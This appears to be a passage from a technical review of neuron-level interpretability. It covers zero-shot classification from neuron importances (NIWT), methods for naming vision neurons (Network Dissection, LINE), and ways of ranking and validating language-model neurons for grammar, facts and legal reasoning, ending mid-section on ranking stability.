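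Selvaraju and colleagues used two datasets. AWA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species, 40 seen and 10 unseen, and describes each species with 85 attributes. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, 150 seen and 50 unseen, with 312 attributes such as throat colour. CUB also has ten written captions for each photograph.

### From a description to a classifier

The first step scores the filters in one layer for each seen class. Let o_c be the network's score for class c, and let a_n(i, j) be the activation of filter n at position (i, j). The importance of the filter is its average gradient:

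α_c(n) = average over all positions of ∂o_c / ∂a_n(i, j)

This is the plain gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues chose it because it varies little between images of the same class, and because they could use it to train new weights in the third step.

The second step learns a linear map from descriptions to importances. The description of a class is a list of numbers k_c, one per attribute, and multiplying it by a matrix W gives a predicted importance for every filter. Training adjusts W to minimise

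loss = 1 − cos(W k_c, α_c)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. If the predicted importances of two filters are 3 and 1 and the observed ones are 1 and 1, the cosine is 0.89 and the loss is 0.11. If the observed ones are 6 and 2, the loss is 0.

The third step adds an output for each unseen class, with random weights w_c. The map predicts the importances for the class from its description, and gradient descent changes w_c until the observed importances match the prediction. This is possible because o_c depends on w_c. If a filter strongly drives one neuron in the last hidden layer, for example, raising the new class's weight on that neuron raises the filter's importance for the class. The full loss is

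loss = 1 − cos(α_c, W k_c) + λ‖w_c − w̄‖

where w̄ is the average weight vector of the seen classes. The cosine ignores length, so without the second term the new classes' scores could be far larger or smaller than the old ones. With λ at 0, accuracy on the unseen AWA2 classes was 33.9%, and with the best λ it was 41.3%.

The network still needs images as input during this step, but they don't have to show the new class. Selvaraju and colleagues used random photographs from ImageNet. Even random noise worked to some extent, because the gradient of a class's score depends much more on the class than on the image.

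### How accurate the importances are

To check that neuron importances are consistent, Selvaraju and colleagues computed them for 10,000 AWA2 images in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a 16-layer image network. The average rank correlation was 0.817 between images of the same class and 0.076 between images of different classes.

Some of this consistency follows from how the importance scores are calculated. In the last hidden layer, the gradient of a class's output is that class's list of weights, so the correlation within a class would be exactly 1 whatever the images showed. The correlation between classes is also low partly because the two lists are gradients of different outputs. An importance score can therefore be very consistent on this test without accurately predicting what happens when a filter is removed.

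The map from descriptions was much less reliable. On seen classes held out from the map's training, predicted and observed importances had average rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.5. Differences between images of the same class explain little of this shortfall. The map makes one prediction per class, and if the importances for two images of a class correlate at 0.817, a perfect prediction should still correlate at about 0.9 (the square root of 0.817) with the importances for each image.

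A shortage of descriptions is a more likely cause. On AWA2, the researchers held out five of the 40 seen classes to decide when to stop training. That left only 35 descriptions for learning the map's 85 numbers per filter, and many different maps fit them equally well.

They also tested the third step on its own, by recovering the weights of the 40 seen classes from their observed importances. The recovered weights gave the original accuracy. Adding random noise ten times the average size of the importances lowered accuracy only slightly, but larger amounts eventually reduced it almost to chance. The method may tolerate errors in the map less well, because random noise with an average of zero can largely cancel out over many training examples, whereas the map makes the same error for a class every time.

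### Reading the results

The main test lets the network choose among seen and unseen classes together. A network that never chose an unseen class could still do well on average, so researchers report the harmonic mean of the accuracy on seen classes (S) and on unseen classes (U):

H = 2SU / (S + U)

H, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes, is 0 if either accuracy is 0. NIWT's best result on AWA2 was an H of 48.1, with 75.5% accuracy on seen classes and 35.3% on unseen ones.

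Selvaraju and colleagues compared NIWT with two methods that match a photograph's features to class descriptions, ALE and Deep Embedding. They used two networks, and either trained only the last layer on the seen classes or fine-tuned all layers. The table gives H for NIWT with attributes and for the better of the two baselines:

| Network | AWA2, NIWT | AWA2, best baseline | CUB, NIWT | CUB, best baseline |
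|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, last layer trained | 27.5 | 42.3 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| ResNet101, fine-tuned | 40.5 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 34.5 |
| VGG16, last layer trained | 36.1 | 42.6 | 26.7 | 31.6 |
| VGG16, fine-tuned | 48.1 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 36.0 |

NIWT has the highest score on each dataset, and the paper calls it the state of the art, but it won only three of the eight comparisons. Its lead of about 10 points on AWA2 shrinks to 5.5 against the best baseline in any setting, and its lead on CUB is one point. With ResNet101, NIWT's best result is below the best baseline on both datasets.

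The comparison puts NIWT at a disadvantage because Selvaraju and colleagues tuned these baselines directly on the test set, to find their best possible performance, but tuned NIWT on separate classes. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that importances predicted from attributes contain enough information to build a useful classifier in some networks.

Captions worked less well than attributes, giving an H of 23.6 on CUB with fine-tuned VGG16. Each class was represented by the average of its captions' word vectors. Averaging discards word order, so "red crown and white breast" and "white crown and red breast" have the same average.

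H depended heavily on the choice of layer. On AWA2 with fine-tuned VGG16, it was 48.1 for the last convolutional layer (conv5_3), 39.3 for conv4_3, 35.5 for conv3_3, and lower still for earlier layers. For the two fully connected layers after conv5_3, it was 40.2 (fc6) and only 1 (fc7). Importances in fc7 are the classifier's weights, so the map has to predict them directly from the attributes. Selvaraju and colleagues had expected this to fail because they think late layers merge the simpler concepts that descriptions mention. They add that a linear map may also be too limited.

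### Naming neurons with the reverse map

Selvaraju and colleagues also trained a linear map in the other direction, from importances to attributes. It scores each attribute from the importances behind a prediction, and the highest-scoring attributes serve as an explanation. For a yellow-headed blackbird, these included a yellow throat and black wings. On CUB, the top attributes included 83.9% of those that applied to the bird.

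To name a single neuron, the method feeds the map a list with a 1 for that neuron and a 0 for every other, and uses the attribute with the highest score as the name. This needs no extra labelling, whereas earlier methods relied on people to name neurons or mark up images.

The 83.9% doesn't show that the neurons' names are right. Importances differ strongly between classes, so a map can identify the species from them and then list its attributes, regardless of which neurons detect those attributes. A fixed list of common bird attributes would also include some of the correct ones, so the figure needs a baseline.

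Suppose every bird with a yellow throat in the training set also has black wings, and one neuron responds only to yellow throats. Its importance is high for exactly the species that have both attributes, so the map cannot distinguish between the two names. The name also depends on which classes the neuron supports, not on what activates it. For example, a neuron that responds to water could raise the scores of ducks and so be named "flat bill". In some misclassified photographs, the named neurons responded to a yellowish area rather than to a specific body part.

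Selvaraju and colleagues also used the gradients to highlight the image regions that contributed to each prediction. About 80% of the highlighted activation fell inside the box around the bird for seen classes, and 79% for unseen ones. This is good evidence that the new classifiers base their predictions on the bird, but a neuron with the wrong name could contribute to the same highlighted region.

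### Naming neurons from labelled image regions

A more direct way to name a neuron is to compare where it activates with where a concept appears. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset for this called Broden, which labels objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, mostly at the level of individual pixels. The method enlarges each filter's activation map to the size of the image, marks the region with the filter's top 0.5% of activations, and compares that region with the region labelled for each concept. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, or intersection over union (IoU). The filter takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

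Marking only the top 0.5% of activations limits how high the IoU can be, which helps explain the low cut-off. If a concept covers 2% of the image area and a filter is active on 0.5%, the IoU is at most 0.25, even when the active area lies entirely within the concept. The method also can't find a concept that Broden lacks.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether the name given to each filter fitted the image patches that activated it most. They used a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, and considered only filters that people could interpret. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by people in the last convolutional layer, compared with 37% and 82% in the first. Some disagreements were between reasonable descriptions of the same pattern, such as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines".

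They also tested whether individual filters match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of filters do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 filters of the last convolutional layer, which replaced each filter with a weighted mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%. Since a later layer can undo the rotation exactly, the network could still compute the same outputs. Individual filters therefore match concepts better than random mixtures do, but the network's accuracy doesn't require them to.

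Three networks retrained from different random weights matched similar numbers of concepts, but batch normalisation reduced the number considerably. Bau and colleagues suspect that the normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the filters away from recognisable concepts.

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues named filters after the concepts they matched and measured how removing filters changed accuracy. The four filters that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing all four lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Keeping only the 20 most important filters and removing the other 492 in the layer left accuracy at 77.7%. The removals show that the filters matter, and their names make sense for ski resorts, but a "snow" filter might still contribute by responding to some other white pattern.

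### Naming neurons with language models

Recent methods are not limited to a list of labelled concepts. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, search for a name in a loop:

1. Start with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random.
2. Ask a language model to propose a new concept, given the names tried so far and their scores.
3. Have an image generator make five pictures of the concept.
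4. Run the pictures through the network and use the neuron's average activation as the concept's score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then ask for one broader concept that unites the top three, and keep the name with the highest score.

For one neuron, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop found "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more. On average, the language model supplied the final name for 25% of neurons, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name.

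Zaigrajew and colleagues scored the names in three ways. The first is the AUC, the probability that a generated picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. The second is the difference between the average activations on the generated pictures and on the photographs, divided by the standard deviation on the photographs. The third is the correlation, across a set of photographs, between the neuron's activation and how well the name fits each photograph, as rated by the model SigLIP.

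LINE had an average AUC of 0.95, while three earlier methods had 0.76 to 0.84. Part of this lead comes from using the same image generator to choose the names and to test them. When LINE used a different generator from the one in the test, its AUC fell but stayed above those of the earlier methods.

The correlations, which were computed without generated pictures, averaged 0.047 for LINE, 0.041 for the best earlier method and 0.024 for the other two. Correlations near 1 would be unrealistic, because most photographs don't contain the concept and SigLIP's ratings are imperfect. Even so, these names explain very little of how the neurons' activations vary across ordinary photographs.

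As a further check, the researchers edited photographs to remove the named object. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation to nearly zero. Other edits failed to remove the object or left artefacts. Because this experiment changes the image rather than the neuron, it can confirm what activates a neuron but not what the neuron contributes to the output.

### Whether a name is too broad or too narrow

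Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined the scores themselves. In one of their examples, a neuron responds only to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
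| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score is the same for "pet" and "animal", and the second is the same for "pet" and "dog". Only the IoU identifies the right name. When people rate only the most strongly activating patches, as in *Network Dissection*, they provide the first kind of score, so they may approve a name that is too broad.

To test 18 scores on real neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues took a correct concept for each neuron and either deleted half of its labels at random or added an equal number of false ones. A good score should fall in both cases. IoU fell for at least 93% of neurons in both tests, and correlation for at least 99%. But when labels were deleted, the difference in average activation fell for only 60% of neurons, and the version of AUC used with generated pictures fell for only 53%. These two scores therefore tend to accept concepts that are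 too narrow.

LINE's own search has the same weakness, because it looks for whatever activates the neuron most. LINE named one neuron "hen" where earlier methods chose "chicken". The researchers regard "hen" as more precise, but LINE would also give that name to a neuron that responds to all chickens and most strongly to hens.

| | NIWT's reverse map | *Network Dissection* | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
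| Basis of the name | Attributes of the classes the neuron supports | Overlap with labelled regions | Activation on generated pictures |
| Possible names | The dataset's attributes | Concepts in Broden | Any short phrase |
| Main score | Share of true attributes recovered for each image | IoU, human ratings | AUC, activation difference, correlation |

A neuron's name may also depend on which images the researcher used. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests this by resampling the images many times, naming the neuron from each sample and recording how often each name appears. Matching neurons in text models to labelled properties, such as tense, raises similar problems.

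### What zero-shot recognition relies on now

Most current systems don't use neuron importance. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes training on large collections of image-text pairs as the dominant approach to learning visual representations that transfer to new tasks. CLIP, the best-known example, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give matching pairs similar vectors. It classifies a photograph by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Many multimodal language models also use newer encoders of this kind to process images. SigLIP 2 encoders take the top nine places in a ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

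The meaning of "zero-shot" has changed as a result. In *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026), it means the model uses no training data from the test dataset. The model may still have seen many pictures of the classes during its original training, which the older definition forbids.

Some researchers still use the older definition. *ZeroDiff++* (Ye, Gowda and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to turn class descriptions into artificial image features, then trains an ordinary classifier on the features generated for unseen classes. Its H is 92.3 on AWA2 and 85.4 on CUB, although it adapts to the test images without using their labels. Its predecessor, ZeroDiff, reached 81.4 and 81.6, still far above NIWT.

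Ye and colleagues report an H of only 29.7 for CLIP on CUB, even though CLIP probably saw the test species in training. But *Incentivizing Generative Zero-Shot Learning via Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Visual Cues* (2026) reports an H of 55.0 for CLIP on the same dataset, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

*CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), the closest current relative of NIWT, predicts the classifier's weights directly, without using neuron importances. It encodes each class description with CLIP and fits a linear map from these vectors to the weights of an existing classifier, using an exact formula instead of gradient descent. Multiplying the map by the vector for a new description gives the new class's weights. H was 60.9 on AWA2 and 46.9 on CUB. When choosing only among the unseen AWA2 classes, the classifier was about 70% accurate, roughly what two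 labelled photographs per class would give.

NIWT failed at this task when it used fc7. CLIP's text vectors explain some of the improvement, since a version of CAST that used AWA2's own attributes and a two-layer map was about 11 points less accurate. But that version still worked, so the H of 1 for fc7 probably has more to do with how NIWT learned its map than with whether descriptions can predict a classifier's weights.

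CAST, like any linear map learned from seen classes, can use only the part of a new description's vector that some combination of the seen descriptions can reproduce. It sends the remainder to zero, because its training data contained nothing about how to map it. Heyden and colleagues found that this remainder was small for giraffes and seals, whose predicted weights were close to those of a classifier trained on real photographs. The remainder was largest for blue whales, whose predicted weights were furthest from the classifier's.

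## Finding the neurons behind a labelled property in language models

*Network Dissection* and LINE start with a neuron and look for a concept that describes it. Researchers who study language models often start instead with a property that people have labelled, such as the past tense, the capital of Ireland or legal reasoning, and look for the neurons behind it. One approach trains a probe to predict the property from the activations and ranks neurons by the probe's weights. Another scores each neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. The two approaches can pick different neurons because a probe can rely on information that the model never uses.

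### Ranking neurons with a probe

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* ranks neurons in three steps:

1. Run labelled sentences through the network and record every neuron's activation at each word.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict each word's label, such as noun or verb, from these activations.
3. For each label, rank the neurons by the absolute value of their weights in the classifier.

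The classifier minimises

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the weights. The λ₁ penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero. The λ₂ penalty deals with duplicates. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. It can use weights of 2 and 0, or 1 and 1. The sum of absolute values is 2 either way, so with the λ₁ penalty alone the choice is arbitrary, and one of the duplicates may end up at the bottom of the ranking. The sum of squares is 4 for the first option and 2 for the second, so the λ₂ penalty favours sharing the weight.

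The study used a translation system and a language model, both LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Its neurons are coordinates of the vector that the network keeps for each word. These are the results for English parts of speech in the translation system:

| Neurons available to the probe | Accuracy, original probe | Accuracy, probe retrained on these neurons |
|---|---|---|
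| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The original probe depends on the neurons it ranks highest. But a new probe trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth of neurons still does fairly well, so the information is spread over much of the network. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech gives 91.6% accuracy, so most of the probe's accuracy could come from recognising individual words.

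Some properties are concentrated in far fewer neurons than others. Months of the year had only a couple of high-ranking neurons, while nouns and verbs had dozens. The ten words that most activated one of the month neurons were nine months and "presidential".

Removing the top-ranked neurons for parts of speech damaged translation less than removing neurons chosen by a different score, which is higher for neurons that behave alike in separately trained copies of the network. This is unsurprising, because translation requires much more than information about parts of speech.

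### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

A probe can do well with the top-ranked neurons because the ranking is good or because the probe itself is good. Antverg and Belinkov separated these explanations by testing each ranking with two different probes. They studied tense, gender, number and other grammatical properties in nine languages, using the 768 coordinates of each word's vector in three layers of multilingual BERT. This gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

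One probe was linear. The other, the Gaussian probe, assumes that activations follow a bell curve. It ranks neurons by picking the best single neuron, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on. Antverg and Belinkov also tried each ranking in reverse, and a random ranking.

In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own proper ranking. In those cases, comparing the two methods by the accuracy of their own probes would compare the probes and show little about the rankings.

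The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate, but partly because it memorised words. To detect this, Antverg and Belinkov gave every word a random label and trained the probes again. A probe can only predict random labels by memorising each word's label, and the Gaussian probe was better at this. Still, with few neurons, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

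### Encoded and used information

None of these tests shows whether the language model uses the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the activations of top-ranked neurons and looked at the words the model predicted. They also added a ranking that needs no probe, called Probeless. Let q(z) be a neuron's average activation on words with the value z, such as past tense. The neuron's score is

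score = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over pairs of values. For example, a neuron that averages 2 on past-tense verbs and 0.5 on present-tense verbs scores 1.5.

The intervention shifts each chosen neuron from one value towards the other:

new activation = old activation + α (q(z′) − q(z))

The multiplier α is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the last one in the chosen group. A change succeeds if the model predicts the same word with a different grammatical value, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". The table gives the success rate in layer 2 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets:

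| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for probing with few neurons, comes last here. Probeless was usually behind on the probing tests but does best or nearly best here. This is good evidence that the neurons that best reveal a property aren't always the ones that best control it.

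However, the test favours Probeless, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest difference. A fairer comparison would move the neurons from every ranking by the same amount.

Setting neurons to zero had far less effect than shifting their values. When the researchers shifted the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender, 49% of predictions became wrong and 37% changed as intended. When they set the same neurons to zero, only 1% became wrong and none changed as intended. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 without affecting the output. From zero ablation alone, they would have concluded that the model hardly uses these neurons.

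### Agreement between rankings

There is no list of the true neurons for a property, so in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) scored each method by how much its top neurons overlap with those of the other methods. They assumed that a neuron chosen by several methods is more likely to be informative.

They first showed why probe accuracy is a poor test of a ranking. A probe for parts of speech that used 100 neurons from BERT reached 95% to 98% accuracy with four of the rankings, and 92% with neurons picked at random.

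The overlap is again intersection over union, so if two lists of 50 share 21 neurons, it is 21/79, or 0.27. These are the average overlaps with the other methods for parts of speech in BERT:

| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Probe with both penalties | 0.258 |
| Probe with absolute-value penalty only | 0.240 |
| Probe with squared penalty only | 0.177 |
| Overlap of high activations with the property | 0.156 |
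| Gaussian probe | 0.086 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons. This applies to the closest pairs, such as Probeless and the probe with both penalties, which shared up to 66%. The probe with only the squared penalty shared at most 29% with any other method.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that voting can let several similar methods outvote a better one, and that it gives a low score to a method that finds a different but equally valid set of neurons. All six methods also rank neurons by the information in their activations, so they could agree perfectly on neurons that the model doesn't use.

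The problem of duplicates arises in recent work on "hallucination neurons", which are supposedly associated with false answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained probes with the absolute-value penalty on all 348,160 MLP neurons, using each neuron's relative contribution to its layer's output. Across three sets of questions, the probes selected 22 neurons in total.

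Of these 22, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. When the researchers switched to the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons for any dataset stayed at the top. The probe had found a signal, but its choice of neurons to represent it was partly arbitrary.

Neurons that detected a property well didn't necessarily have much control over it either. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, seven neurons were enough to correctly rank a random wrong answer against a random right answer to biomedical questions 95.5% of the time. Setting those neurons to zero lowered accuracy only from 48.6% to 47.7%. If they caused false answers, accuracy should have risen.

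### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons behind single facts, and scored them by their effect on the answer instead of using a probe. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and computed a form of integrated gradients for each MLP neuron:

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's activation, and P′ is its derivative. They approximated the integral with 20 steps. To find the neurons for a fact, they did the following:

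1. Write several differently worded prompts for the fact (about nine on average).
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that survive for more than 70% of the prompts.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording or grammar of a particular prompt. Dai and colleagues raised or lowered the 70% threshold for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. The resulting average of 4.13 therefore reflects their settings and doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

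As written, the formula moves one neuron at a time, so each neuron's score equals the drop in probability when that neuron is set to zero. But the search took only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, and moving each of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons separately would have required more than six million gradient calculations. The implementation therefore probably moved many neurons together, so its scores may not match the effects of ablating single neurons.

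Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen for their high activations lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts in the model. They edited the vector that each chosen neuron adds to the model's running total, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they made the same edit to random neurons.

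### Stored facts or word patterns

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar, using sentences in which BERT has to choose between a singular word ("this" or "that") and a plural one ("these" or "those"). The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

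Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" and "both" that were not used in the search. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word appears more often with plural nouns, but it is also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar, and they suspect that the same is true of the neurons for facts.

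The edits also rarely changed the model's choice. Across four sets of sentences, suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of correct choices. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The 29% drop that Dai and colleagues report is compatible with these results because it is relative to the original probability. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.90, a 29% drop leaves it at 0.64, which still makes it the top prediction.

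Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits a whole MLP weight matrix instead of a few neurons. It nearly always changes the answer to the edited prompt, but the change often doesn't carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL give Rome as Canada's capital, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain.

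These failures show that the edits don't change a belief the way a person would expect. They are weaker evidence that the MLPs don't store the original facts, since an edit can miss part of what a model has stored. The same search also finds grammar neurons, but the MLPs could store both facts and grammar.

A more direct objection is to the third step of the search, which assumes that different wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this by finding neurons for each wording separately. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one wording, divided by the number found for at least one. If the search finds neurons A and B for one wording, B and C for a second, and D and E for a third, only B appears more than once, so the score is 1/5. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts scored below the researchers'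 threshold under all three search methods they tried, and the average score for these facts was about 0.03.

Erasing the neurons found for one wording of these facts scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others, where 1 is complete success. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues keep the idea of knowledge neurons, but propose that the neurons are specific to a particular way of asking about a fact and that attention determines which ones are used. For some facts, including about half of those they tested in GPT-2, the original idea remains a reasonable approximation.

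*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that the neurons direct information instead of storing it. When the search was repeated on 20 prompts in one layer, the same eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 points on average. Twenty prompts in one layer are too little evidence to settle the question, but the overlap conflicts with the earlier finding that unrelated facts share almost no neurons.

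### Neurons for legal reasoning

Newer studies look for neurons behind whole professional domains. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models with about 4 to 20 billion parameters. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions on Chinese, US and Swiss law, and four comparison tasks in maths, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation.

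They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, averaged the result over training examples, and selected the top 0.5%. This gave between 1,305 neurons in GPT-OSS-20B and 9,338 in Gemma-3-12B. (They count coordinates inside the attention blocks as neurons too.) They then set the selected neurons to zero on separate test questions, and did the same to an equal number of random neurons. Here are some of the results, in percent:

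| Model | Task | Intact | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Chinese law | 68.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Maths | 86.4 | 0.2 | 84.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Chinese law | 28.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Swiss law | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Physical reasoning | 83.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Physical reasoning | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

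According to the paper, removing random neurons left performance almost identical to the baseline. That holds for Qwen3-14B on most tasks, but in Gemma-3-12B random removal nearly doubled accuracy on Chinese law and cut accuracy on Swiss law by more than 30 points.

The scores near zero are also suspicious. The physical reasoning questions have two options, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still get about half right by guessing. A score of 0% suggests that the model no longer gives answers in a form that can be scored. The intact Gemma-4-E4B scores only 0.8% on the same questions, so its answers are probably also in the wrong form. Some of the selected neurons may therefore help the model to produce a valid answer of any kind, and have little to do with law.

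Testing the neurons on other tasks helps to separate these possibilities. In both Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, removing the neurons for one task had little effect on most others, though performance on the three legal tasks tended weakly to fall together. In the two Qwen3 models, removing the neurons for almost any task ruined performance on nearly all the tasks.

Onami and colleagues then excluded the neurons that appeared in the lists for all seven tasks. There were none in GPT-OSS-20B, 316 out of 5,529 in Qwen3-8B, and 2,055 out of 5,570 in Llama-3.1-8B. In all seven models, removing the neurons that remained on a task's list mainly damaged that task. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern after excluding neurons common to its tasks.

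This is reasonable evidence for task-specific neurons, but the evidence for neurons specific to law is weaker. The lists for the legal tasks overlap with one another, but in four models they also overlap substantially with the lists for medicine and physical reasoning. This may be partly because all of these tasks use multiple-choice questions. The format can't explain all of the overlap, because in GPT-OSS-20B the legal lists also overlap with the neurons listed for maths, where the model writes out a solution.

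The result also depends on the cut-off. Removing the top 1% of neurons reduced performance to nearly zero on every task, while removing fewer than about 100 neurons had little effect.

### Choosing a control group

Comparing selected neurons with random ones can rule out that the damage comes only from the number of neurons removed. It can't show that the selected neurons are specific to a domain, because a few neurons matter to everything the model does, and a random sample will probably miss them. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) calls these keystone neurons. In its tests, removing them made models collapse completely, while removing equally many random neurons from the same kinds of module did limited damage. Removing neurons with large weights did more harm than removing random ones but didn't cause a complete collapse.

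Some domain results are hard to interpret. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), zeroing the 1% of neurons with the highest average activation lowered medical performance by 20%, and zeroing the top 5% lowered it by 62.6%. The study concludes that a small set of neurons carries important medical information, but the most active neurons may be equally important for unrelated topics, such as cooking. *Truth Neurons* (2025) compares its selected neurons with an equal number drawn uniformly from the model, which controls for the size of the group but not for the layers the neurons come from.

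*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) uses stricter controls to look for neurons that push audio-language models towards or away from judging a speaker to be cognitively impaired. With only two possible judgements, any group of neurons that shifts the decision will look specific to one of them. The researchers therefore compare each selected group with 20 random groups that have the same number of neurons in every layer. For the eight groups with the largest effects on one dataset, they draw 20 more random groups that also match the selected neurons in how often and how strongly they activate.

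Another check is to compare the damage across tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removing a circuit of neurons reduced accuracy more on its own task than on other tasks, and the gap averaged 29.7% of baseline accuracy. Circuits made of larger components showed no such gap. Damage on the task used to select the neurons could still reflect that task's format or wording. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* avoids this by never testing neurons on the task used to select them. If accuracy then falls more within a domain than outside it, that is better evidence for domain neurons than a collapse on a single benchmark.

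## Checking whether a neuron ranking is stable

Control groups can show that a list of selected neurons matters more than chance would predict. They don't show whether a researcher who repeated the search would find the same neurons. Four checks address this, and each changes a different part of the measurement. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

| Check | What changes | Errors it exposes |
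|---|---|---|
| Split the data in half | The examples | Too few examples, random rounding error |
| Change the prompts | The wording, template or counterfactual | Neurons that respond to the form of the prompt and not to the task |
| Change the scoring method | The formula or the scored output | Approximation error, different meanings of "important" |
| Retrain the network from another seed | The random starting weights and order of the data | Accidents of one training run |

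Splitting the data takes almost no extra computation, because the researcher usually has a score for every example and only has to average the scores in two groups. Changing the prompts or the method requires at least one more scoring run. Retraining a language model can easily take more computation than the rest of the study.

A ranking can pass all four checks and still be wrong, since a method with a constant error repeats it every time. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise treats split-half overlap as a test of the scores' stability, not of the circuit's quality.

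### The full ranking and the top of it

A rank correlation compares the positions of all neurons in two rankings, while an overlap score compares only the neurons at the top, so one can be high when the other is low.

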